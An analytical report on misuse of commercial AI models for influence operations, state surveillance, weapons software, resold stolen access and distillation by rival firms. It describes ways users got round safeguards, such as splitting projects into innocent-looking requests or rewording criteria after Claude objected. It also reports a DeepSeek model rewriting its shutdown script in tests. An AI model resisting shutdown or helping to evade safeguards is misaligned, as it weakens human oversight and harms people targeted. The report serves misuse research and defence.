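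Claude also did personnel work for the station. It drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and helped score employees' articles to decide whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scores gave weight to political views, the operator renamed the criteria in neutral terms and continued. Claude refused the most dangerous request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operator then switched to attributing claims to anonymous sources.

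The station had been on the air for years before anyone there used Claude, so its audience can't be attributed to the model. Claude saved the operator labour and perhaps made the Russian origin of the material harder for listeners to notice. Anthropic sees the same pattern across its nine influence cases, where the widest real audiences came from state media that already had them.

### Rating how far a campaign spreads

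Both companies rate these campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, a specialist in influence operations, devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020. The scale runs from one to six and measures how far the content has spread from where the campaign planted it.

| Category | Where the content has reached | Examples from the two companies' reports |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Batches of 50 posts praising Kenya's energy minister |
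| Two | Several platforms or several communities, but not both | GTG-54002; a network of about 1,000 fake accounts for influencing Malaysian voters |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Invented Bengali news videos for rural Bangladesh |
| Four | Mainstream media | The radio operation in Bangui; campaigns in Argentina and several African countries |

A campaign reaches category five when celebrities spread its message, and category six when it provokes a government response or other real-world action, or when it calls for violence.

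The scale is useful because investigators can apply it using public evidence, and because it ignores how much a campaign produces. But one category can cover very different cases. OpenAI gave a low category four to a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but a few of its articles appeared on regional news sites. OpenAI gave the same rating to a campaign that placed pro-Russian articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline and no credible evidence that he exists. The photograph used for him also appears on the profile of a law student from St Petersburg.

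The scale also measures exposure rather than belief, so it can underrate a campaign that works on a few people in private. Anthropic gives category two to an operation it links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators had an AI agent read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, copy the activist's style and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts, some of them inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't know they were talking to an AI. There were only a few dozen of them, which counts for little on the scale, even though the messages appeared to come from someone they trusted.

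### Does AI-written persuasion work?

Experiments suggest that chatbots can change people's political opinions when people pay attention. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 19 models on hundreds of political issues, with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. Talking with a model changed people's opinions roughly 40% to 50% more than reading a short message the model had written. Models became much more persuasive when they were trained to persuade or told to pack their answers with facts and evidence. Tailoring the arguments to the individual helped much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

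These results are consistent with the failure of GTG-54002. The researchers recruited participants, so every message had a reader. A fake news site has to compete for readers with everything else on the internet, and publishing more articles doesn't solve that problem. In a Russian-linked campaign that OpenAI observed, some posts from a single AI-written batch got tens of thousands of views and others got almost none. The main difference seemed to be the popularity of the accounts that posted them. This wasn't a controlled test, since the posts also differed in content, but it fits the other cases.

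The experiments also help explain why fraud looks like the more effective use of chatbots. Models persuade best in conversation, and a dating app starts conversations with people who are looking for them. The operator may also need only a small share of 25,000 people to buy coins, rather than having to convince the public. The comparison is rough because the experiments measured political opinions, not willingness to pay. They also used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more persuasive.

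### Did competition affect the safeguards?

No public evidence shows that a developer weakened or delayed a safeguard in any of these cases because of a rival, but developers are unlikely to admit this in their own reports.

Competition may discourage developers from adding safeguards for companion apps. A developer could require proof that users know they are talking to a machine, or train its model to stop playing a role more readily. Both measures would annoy honest customers, who could switch to a less demanding developer, but nobody has shown that this risk influenced Anthropic's choices.

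The reports contain better evidence of cooperation. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan campaign, and a lead from Meta started OpenAI's investigation of the Godsin articles. Sharing a tip takes little work and doesn't delay a launch, so companies can do it while competing hard on everything else.

Some evidence supports the prediction that abuse moves to less guarded models. After ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister, the user's later status reports suggested that Chinese law enforcement had gone ahead without it. OpenAI says the wider effort used AI models that the operators ran themselves, especially Chinese ones, but it doesn't establish which model, if any, replaced ChatGPT in that campaign. The dating studio is a weaker example because it used several companies' models for different jobs, and nothing suggests it chose any of them for loose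 safeguards.

The prediction that developers act fastest on abuse that harms their own interests is harder to judge. Victims of a romance scam rarely know which model was used to write the messages, so they can hardly sue its developer, yet both companies closed the accounts without a public scandal forcing them to. But closing fraudulent accounts takes little effort, and the steps Anthropic lists against the dating studio are bans and shared information, with no new rule for companion apps.

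## State agencies and weapons builders using commercial models

Intelligence services and weapons programmes need engineers, who are scarce and expensive, and a commercial coding agent can now do part of an engineer's work. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes police, intelligence officers and weapons developers who used Claude for such work. Nearly all the public evidence on these cases comes from that report, and the news coverage mostly repeats it.

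### A national surveillance system built by one consultant

The Malian case, GTG-50027, involved a single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, who worked with the state intelligence service, ANSE. The subscriber used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a platform for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Anthropic says that the platform "monitors" these cards, while Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026) says only that it is capable of doing so. It is unclear how many people ANSE has investigated with it.

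Lakana 360 collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise someone's voice after they change SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match people against the national biometric register. An AI model also writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, and the dossier tool originally required a warrant. The consultant asked for that requirement to be removed, and the new version left the warrant check off by default and kept data indefinitely. The missing check could have serious consequences, because Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists.

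Claude helped design and build the software but did not analyse the intercepted data. The finished platform runs on local computers with other AI models, so banning the consultant stopped further development with Claude but did not shut down the platform.

*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Mali "ultimately" deployed the platform with other models. This is weak evidence that bans push abuse to less guarded models, because an intelligence service has good reason to keep intercepted calls off an American company's servers and may have planned to use local models from the start. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, gave more direct evidence when he told Sabin that the company had seen users move to open-source models after its safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble, though he gave no numbers.

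A ban can achieve more when it comes earlier, as in June 2026, when Anthropic closed an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic linked the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. The system was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that the company had used the system's later stages against real targets. The system closely resembled one in a leaked S2T brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories described in 2023, so this case also has some independent support.

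### Security agencies in Iran and China

Two linked Iranian units, GTG-34007, used 16 Claude accounts. Anthropic has high confidence that they were associated with paramilitary and domestic security bodies. One unit, with offices across Iran's provinces, claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. It used Claude in an analysis of 155,216 tweets that picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Claude also built the unit a web interface for Arman, a case-management system whose files record people's national ID numbers, beliefs, criminal records and social media accounts, and include a tab for "action".

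The other unit, in the city of Qom, used Claude to do its engineering work. Its main product was a Firefox extension disguised as a prayer-times tool, which collected the identities of social media users on a large scale. Both units used Claude for continuing work, so they probably lost more from the ban than ANSE did. But the ban couldn't withdraw the extension, which was already in use.

The Chinese operations that Anthropic groups as GTG-14021 produced more documents than software. A municipal cyber police unit had Claude Code query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. The unit also tracked "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", an overseas account that publishes protest footage and censored news from China. A local state security bureau automated daily briefings on dissidents abroad and wrote a manual so that colleagues could do the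 same. The bureau also asked for the start, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. A police academy student obtained guidance that named ten private citizens for "control" through measures such as coercive questioning, close monitoring and stopping them from filing petitions.

Klein told Sabin that AI is making surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. In another Chinese case, a religious affairs intelligence unit had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month.

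However, lower costs could eventually widen the range of targets. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) argues that many people are protected by the cost of searching through data about them, rather than by secrecy. In one test, models had to work out which invented social media accounts belonged to the same person. A typical task contained 37,000 words, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model than any in the surveillance cases, took about 11 minutes to produce an assessment. The posts were artificial, so the test is a better guide to speed than to accuracy on real people.

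### A guided rocket and a drone swarm

Anthropic presented weapons software as a new form of misuse, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). It described six cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

The Yemeni cell, GTG-87001, was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. It used Claude Code in place of software engineers, mainly on the programs that steer and stabilise a vehicle in flight. It ran several copies of Claude at once, using one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code.

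The rocket seems to have got furthest. The cell test-fired one, and within hours its members asked Claude what had gone wrong. This is good evidence that the test failed, since they had no obvious reason to mislead a tool they were asking for help. The fault could have been in either Claude's software or the hardware. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon, but it saw only part of the programme. The cell had also built simulation software that works offline, so it can continue some of the work without Claude.

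Anthropic did not identify the cell's members. El Deeb (2026) notes in the Associated Press story *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI* that the Houthi rebels control northern Yemen. Hazam al-Assad, a member of their political bureau, told her it was "unreasonable and illogical" that the Houthis would rely on open sources to develop weapons. He said they have modern production capabilities of their own, which may be true even if some of their engineers used Claude.

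The Russian team, GTG-27005, was developing a swarm of drones that would crash into their targets and explode. The team used Claude Code to write and test software to coordinate the drones, select targets (including people), and order a detonation without human approval. It started in mid-May 2026 and repeatedly used a location in Ukraine's Donetsk region as its demonstration target. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards. Anthropic reports no test flight, so it is unclear whether the swarm would have worked.

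Anthropic considers the team a small group of freelancers rather than a state body. The team used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. It claimed to have funding from Russia's defence ministry and two state research programmes, but Anthropic could not verify this.

Both groups already had hardware and relevant expertise, so Claude replaced scarce programmers rather than turning beginners into weapons builders. Anthropic has tested how well models do this kind of programming by having them write software for a simulated drone, see the result of each flight and revise their code. Opus 5 hit its target in 20% of 540 launches and Sonnet 5 in 0.7%. Against a parked, brightly coloured car, Opus 5 succeeded 80% of the time, but no model could reliably hit a camouflaged or evading vehicle. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, succeeded 1.6% of the time overall, although it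 did much better at dropping a payload on a stationary target. The tests didn't compare people working with and without a model, so they don't measure uplift, but they suggest that losing access to the best models could set a weapons team back on the harder tasks.

### Harmful projects made of ordinary requests

Anthropic's rules prohibit weapons development and surveillance without consent. Claude still did substantial work for every group in the table below, although it or the surrounding safeguards stopped some requests:

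| Case | What Claude or its safeguards refused | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Malian consultant | No refusals reported | Design and engineering for the platform |
| Iranian units | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | Many requests for surveillance software |
| Chinese police academy student | A weekly report on suppressing unrest | Guidance naming ten people, after further prompting |
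| Other Chinese security bodies | No refusals reported | Automated reports and profiles of activists |
| Yemeni cell | Many requests | Flight software and help with a failed test |
| Russian drone team | No refusals reported | Core software for the swarm |

Claude refused when the Iranian units explicitly asked it to profile people, but they could often still get the software for doing so. Browser extensions, web interfaces for databases and software that keeps an aircraft stable all have many legitimate uses, and a safeguard that checks one request at a time can't reliably tell these from harmful ones. Blocking every request that might belong to a weapons project would also block hobbyists and civilian drone companies.

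The Yemeni cell hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions, so that no single session revealed the whole project. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from GTG-30006, an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the developer divided the work into small web-development tasks. Bad actors can divide up purchases too. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for goods with civilian and military uses, and Anthropic says each request seemed "individually mundane". Programmers normally break large projects into small tasks, so splitting up work is not always an attempt to deceive.

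An invented example shows how much a developer can gain by looking at a user's whole history. Suppose that one account in a million belongs to a weapons builder, and that each request the builder sends is only 5% more likely to come from a weapons builder than from an honest user. A single request then tells the developer almost nothing. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, 200 of them multiply the odds by

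1.05²⁰⁰ ≈ 17,000,

which raises them from one in a million to about 1 to 58. If the builder divides the same requests equally among four accounts, the odds for each account rise only about elevenfold, and all four remain hidden among innocent users. Real requests overlap, so the evidence would build up more slowly. Even at 1 to 58, most of the accounts a developer flagged would be innocent, and somebody would need to review them before banning anyone.

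Splitting a project into smaller requests doesn't explain every failure. The Chinese state security bureau told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state, and the student's request was suspicious enough for Claude to refuse it at first. In Mali, a request to remove a warrant check from a phone surveillance tool should have looked suspicious. Better refusal training might have stopped these requests, even with no information about the wider project.

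### The new classifiers and other developers' cases

After finding the weapons cases, Anthropic introduced classifiers to detect and block requests related to weapons development and high-yield explosives. Anthropic expects them to be imperfect because civilian engineers use the same skills, but argues that starting with something and improving it is better than leaving the risk unaddressed. It gives no figures for how many weapons projects the classifiers catch or how many honest engineers they block. Its response to the surveillance cases was less specific. It improved its detection methods and is using the findings to train models and develop new safeguards.

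Anthropic's rules already banned weapons design, so it could have built these classifiers earlier, just as it tightened its biology safeguards before it had proof of danger. No public evidence shows that it delayed them because of a rival. It may instead have paid less attention to conventional weapons because cyberattacks and biology are among the best-studied misuse risks.

OpenAI has published comparable surveillance cases, although its users asked for less. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. Another user wanted project plans and promotional material for a tool to scan social media for political and religious content. Neither used ChatGPT to carry out the monitoring. When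 other users tried to identify a petition's organisers in Mongolia and the funders of an X account critical of China, ChatGPT returned only public information, which didn't include the answers. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) reports that accounts probably based in China also sought help designing social media monitoring systems.

These users may have made more progress with other models. OpenAI warned in February 2026 that bad actors may use different models at different stages of their work, which would prevent any single company from seeing the whole project.

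Comparable weapons cases from other developers are harder to find. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, covers two influence campaigns. Other developers may have had no weapons cases, failed to detect them or chosen not to publish them. Anthropic says that weapons and surveillance misuse is "not just a Claude problem". It has an interest in saying so because the claim makes its own record look less unusual, but its simulations show that at least one other company's model can do some of the same work.

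## Stolen accounts, resold access and the copying of models

Several of the bad actors in earlier sections reached Claude through accounts that weren't theirs. GTG-50029, the lone hacktivist, used stolen keys for a month, the dating studio got most of its accounts through resellers, and virologists used another reseller. They all used a market that supplies AI models to people whom the developers have banned or don't serve, and to people who want to pay less than the developers charge. According to Anthropic, rival developers also use this market, and train their own models on Claude's answers.

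### How the market works

An API key is a string of characters that lets a program send requests to a model and charges them to the key's owner. A session token does a similar job for a person who has already logged in. Anyone who holds a key or token can use it, and Anthropic says several criminal groups now steal almost nothing else.

Most stolen access comes from customers who accidentally left their keys in public code, mobile apps or websites, where thieves run automated searches for them. Other thieves set up websites that offer cheap access to AI models and persuade visitors to install a program that collects their login details. Resetting a stolen login helps only briefly, because the program collects the new one too.

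The thieves usually sell to brokers, who supply resellers. A reseller pools many accounts behind one service and replaces each account when its credit runs out or the developer bans it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Resellers also open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. Much of the demand comes from China, where Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude. The services there are known as "transfer stations", according to a joint advisory by the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026).

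A stolen API key is worth more to an attacker than the price of a subscription, because the attacker can sell it, run attacks at the owner's expense and hide their identity by using the owner's account.

Resold access lets malicious users get past regional checks, identity checks and bans. Refusal training and classifiers still apply, whoever pays for the request, but account monitoring is weaker because a reseller can spread one person's requests over many accounts and mix them with other people's. Some thieves also target the companies that test models for developers, or the programmes that give vetted users extra access, hoping to reach models that aren't on general sale.

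### A fake reseller and an attack on thirty companies

Buyers in this market have little protection from the sellers. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

Google found a similar deception in the criminal underground. The sellers of a service called Xanthorox claimed it was an independent model, but it ran on commercial models whose safeguards had been bypassed. Criminals who think they are avoiding the big developers' products may therefore still be using them.

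GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology companies, and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million after stealing about 26 gigabytes in one theft. The criminal then targeted the AI industry, tricking one company's automated testing system into handing over its keys to accounts with several AI developers. The criminal used the stolen keys to run further attacks on that company and others.

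The next campaign hit about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, using much the same method against each. The criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. Anthropic stresses that the keys came from its customers' systems and that the criminal never got into Anthropic's own systems. That is reassuring about the unreleased model, but less so for the customers, whose security Anthropic can't control.

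### Copying by competitors

Distillation means training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers. It is an ordinary technique and much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic calls it illicit when it is a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model without permission.

In February 2026 the company accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. (An exchange is a request and its answer.) By September it had a longer list and much larger numbers:

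| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Trained its Qwen models on Claude's reasoning |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed customers' requests to Claude and trained on some of the results |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with selected customers |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Had Claude clean and grade training data |
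| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Ran its own users' conversations through Claude |

The periods differ, so the totals can mislead. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's and about half of Alibaba's.

The Alibaba case, GTG-16005, is the largest copying campaign that Anthropic has measured. It peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Besides copying Claude's answers, Alibaba used Claude to help build the systems in which it develops its models.

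Anthropic's count for Alibaba grew quickly. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic told US senators about nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. The letter became public on June 24. Even if Alibaba had kept up its peak rate every day from then until the end of July, it would have added only about 114 million exchanges, for a total of 143 million. So either the letter's count stopped some time before the letter became public, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

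In the Moonshot case, GTG-16002, the company gave customers Claude's answers when they thought they were using its Kimi model. Over ten days, Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 of their requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, which would look normal for almost any user. Counting requests per account would miss this, so Anthropic had to find the links between accounts. Alibaba's accounts averaged about 850 requests a day at the peak, but a coding agent can also make hundreds in an afternoon.

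Two customers who had chosen a Chinese model ended up sending sensitive material to an American company. One, an engineer building a system for a large state-owned company, gave the internal code of several Chinese firms and passwords that still worked to what he or she thought was Kimi. The other, who was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, wanted an analysis of one person's movements from surveillance footage. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers where their material was going.

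Google and OpenAI also report copying. Google stopped a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It traced such attempts to private companies and researchers all over the world, so the practice extends beyond China. According to the website dearhueman, OpenAI complained in a February memo to members of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride on the capabilities" of American companies. This account of the memo is second-hand and adds little evidence.

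### How strong the evidence is

In February Anthropic explained how it identified the companies. It compared internet addresses and technical details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms. The methods are sensible, but outsiders can't check the underlying records.

The American agencies support the general charge. In their advisory, they say six Chinese companies have copied American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. It isn't clear how much of this comes from the agencies' own intelligence and how much from the developers. The advisory also contains at least one mistake, because it says DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models weren't released until August and September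 2025.

Its claim that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is also doubtful. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, made the same accusation in July. Yet Anthropic's September report says that only one distillation case involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and it attributes the attempt on Fable it describes to Zhipu. The report's account of Moonshot names only Opus.

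Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the accusation by pointing out that Fable became public on July 1 and Kimi K3 on July 15 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Two weeks is too short to train a frontier model from scratch, but a company could add copied answers near the end of training. Fable was also in the news in June, so some people may have had access before July 1. The dates make heavy use of Fable unlikely but don't rule out some use. They don't affect the claims about Opus, which had been available for longer.

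The companies have said very little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed reported the February accusations. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). According to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg after the September report, and DeepSeek didn't reply to a question sent outside office hours.

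China's commerce ministry gave the fullest reply, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called the American accusations groundless and said that distillation is common practice, that American companies also distil Chinese models, and that Washington wants to protect a monopoly. The ministry was answering the US government, a day before Anthropic published its claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek had served Claude's answers as their own. The ministry's general defence of distillation wouldn't cover that conduct, or the use of stolen cards and false names.

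### Do copied models lose the safeguards?

Anthropic argues that copying is dangerous because it spreads a model's abilities without its safeguards. In its own experiments, distillation from a frontier model helped another model towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied answers contained little about either subject. Anthropic attributes this to the student model picking up general reasoning, which helps with nearly everything. This is plausible, but the report gives no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect is.

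The claim about safeguards is partly true by definition, because classifiers and account monitoring run outside the model and copying its answers can't reproduce them. Refusals are different, because a student model trained on a teacher's refusals should learn to refuse some things too. But the copiers mostly wanted coding, reasoning and agent work, which rarely produces refusals, and they could discard any that appeared. A copied model therefore probably starts out with weak refusals.

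The developer of a copied model can still add safeguards, just as it would to a model trained from scratch. Anthropic wrote in February that copied models were "unlikely to retain" the original safeguards, and in September that these "do not transfer". Neither statement shows how well guarded Qwen or Kimi is when it reaches the public. That depends on the safeguards Alibaba and Moonshot add and, if they publish the weights, on what other people do to the models.

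Zhipu's conduct is the best evidence that a company copying AI models wanted a potentially dangerous ability. According to Anthropic, Zhipu prepared for the release of its GLM 5.3 model by trying to copy the hacking skills of leading American models. It started with Fable but gave up because the model's cyber safeguards made its answers much less useful. Zhipu's employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, specifically because they thought these had weaker safeguards. Hacking skills are also useful for defence, so this doesn't show that Zhipu wanted to help attackers.

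It does give unusually direct support to the prediction that abuse moves to the least guarded model that is capable enough, because Anthropic observed both the switch and the reason for it. One of the two substitutes was an older Anthropic model. A developer that guards its newest model well but keeps selling one with weaker safeguards may only shift abuse from one of its products to another.

### A safety problem or a commercial one

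Developers have commercial reasons to stop copying, apart from any danger it poses. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion when it accused Alibaba of copying in June. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market launches, thought investors would worry mainly about how copying could affect Anthropic's profits, according to *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Bloomberg that copying lets rivals develop models faster and perhaps sell them for less. He also said that Anthropic uses distillation to improve its own models, as 林 reports.

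Anthropic has asked Congress to respond with export controls on advanced computing. Existing controls cover chips and some software, but Kevin Wolf, a former US export official, told Osmonbekov that sending questions to a model doesn't count as exporting it. Tighter chip controls would hold back all of the Chinese companies' work, whether or not they had copied anything. Tian Feng, who once led a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". He isn't neutral either, since Anthropic later accused SenseTime of training on bought Claude conversations. Anthropic replies in effect that copying on this scale needs advanced chips, and it supported the controls before these disputes.

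Google has a similar commercial interest but presents copying as less dangerous. It calls copying intellectual property theft and says that it typically poses no risk to average users, only to developers and companies that provide models. Several experts whom Shen quotes object to calling it theft, because nobody holds copyright in a model's answers.

Anthropic's definition of illicit distillation also depends on secrecy, scale and permission, so it would cover a copier with excellent safeguards. The company's objection is therefore broader than its safety argument, which is a good reason to ask for the measurements behind that argument. But a developer can profit from preventing a real danger, and the Zhipu case would be worrying even if Anthropic had no financial interest.

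### Hidden reasoning and tighter access

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this is the most valuable part for someone copying the model. Anthropic says Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes stolen conversations less useful for training. Google also usually gives users only a summary of Gemini's reasoning and treats the full version as something to protect. Fear of copying is clearly one reason developers hide the full reasoning, but a summary also makes it harder for honest users to see where a model went wrong.

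The effect on access is more mixed. Anthropic says it keeps Claude out of China for national security reasons, so it would presumably do so even if nobody copied its models. But signs of resale can now lead to an identity check, and users who fail it lose their accounts. Anthropic has seen no attempt to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which aren't available to the general public. Restricting a model's release therefore seems to protect the developer's profits as well as the public, which makes the developer's motive harder to judge.

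Competition has made at least one developer more careful about copying, because copying helps its rivals, although in the race model competition makes developers less careful. Anthropic built classifiers to detect copying, changed how Claude presents its reasoning and traced accounts to individual researchers. For the dating studio, whose victims were people outside the company, it reported only banning accounts and sharing information. This fits the prediction that developers work hardest on abuse that harms them. Scale may explain part of the difference, since 151 million exchanges are easier to notice and more damaging to ignore.

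These efforts have not quickly solved the problem. Anthropic announced its defences in February, but the largest campaign it has measured ran from May to July.

### What the checks have achieved, and what they cost

Banning accounts alone seems to achieve little against a reseller with many accounts. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so it can close them together.

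Sharing intelligence helps with this. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a company that identifies one reseller may expose several copiers. Anthropic gives technical clues to other developers, cloud companies and the authorities, and evidence from other companies helped it identify some culprits in February. Nobody has published how many campaigns such sharing has stopped. Sharing also can't do much about resellers that hide who owns them. Anthropic says MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own.

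Anthropic also doesn't say how many accounts have failed its identity checks, or how many of those belonged to honest people. In February it tightened checks on student accounts, security researchers and start-ups because fraudsters were abusing those routes. Many honest users in these groups have little money or no large employer to vouch for them, so an extra check may hinder them more than it hinders a reseller with thousands of spare identities. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the earlier parts of some conversations, although programmers can have innocent reasons for doing so.

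Secret measures also have drawbacks. In July Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code, which had been tracking whether users were in China, according to Hale's *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic may not mind losing users it was trying to keep out, but other customers could reasonably wonder what else the program checks.

The American agencies go further and advise developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers, to make the copied answers less valuable. Google already has defences that can make a student model perform worse. An honest customer wrongly suspected of copying may never find out that the answers were deliberately made worse, and could use them in a working program, whereas a customer who is wrongly banned knows about it and can appeal.

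## Open-weight models that anyone can modify

Identity checks and bans work only on people who use a developer's own service, so they can't stop someone who downloads an open-weight model's weights (its trained parameters) and runs the model elsewhere. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 are mostly Chinese, and on many tasks they are only a few months behind the best closed ones.

### From R1 to Kimi K3

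In January 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its ability and efficiency shocked investors and drove down the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Many Chinese developers had started by building on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and R1 showed that they no longer had to.

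R1 scored slightly above average against leading American models in DeepSeek's own safety tests, but the company rated it "relatively unsafe" without extra risk controls, according to Parameter's *DeepSeek flags safety bypass risks in open AI models*. The comparison included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so DeepSeek ran at least part of it after releasing R1's weights. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had also tested its models for more serious dangers. The company published no details.

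R1 was more famous than useful, though *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) surely exaggerates in claiming that nobody did economically valuable work with it. The paper says GLM-5.3, from Z.ai (also called Zhipu), and Moonshot's Kimi K3 are different because they can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Each model solved 69% of the tasks in one software engineering test, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), an article about a report from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Anthropic accuses Z.ai and Moonshot of training on Claude's answers.

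### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor how people use them, ban users or recall the model. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that people who have downloaded the weights can copy, alter and redistribute the model without the developer seeing it.

Refusals are part of the model, so they come with the download, but further training can remove them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for someone with the weights. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data probably gives longer-lasting protection, though a determined user can try to teach the model the omitted material.

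Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the provider's filters. In tests by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without those filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The tests concerned losing control of a model rather than misuse, but they suggest that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on the provider's filters.

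Size still limits who can use the largest models privately. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Even if each parameter took only half a byte, the weights would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most people therefore use such models through a hosting company, which can monitor traffic and ban users much as a closed developer can. But a bad actor can look for a host that doesn't do this, and a state agency or a well-funded criminal group can rent the hardware. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) reports that, among models of known size, those with over 100 billion parameters account for only 1% of downloads on Hugging Face, though a single download can equip a whole organisation.

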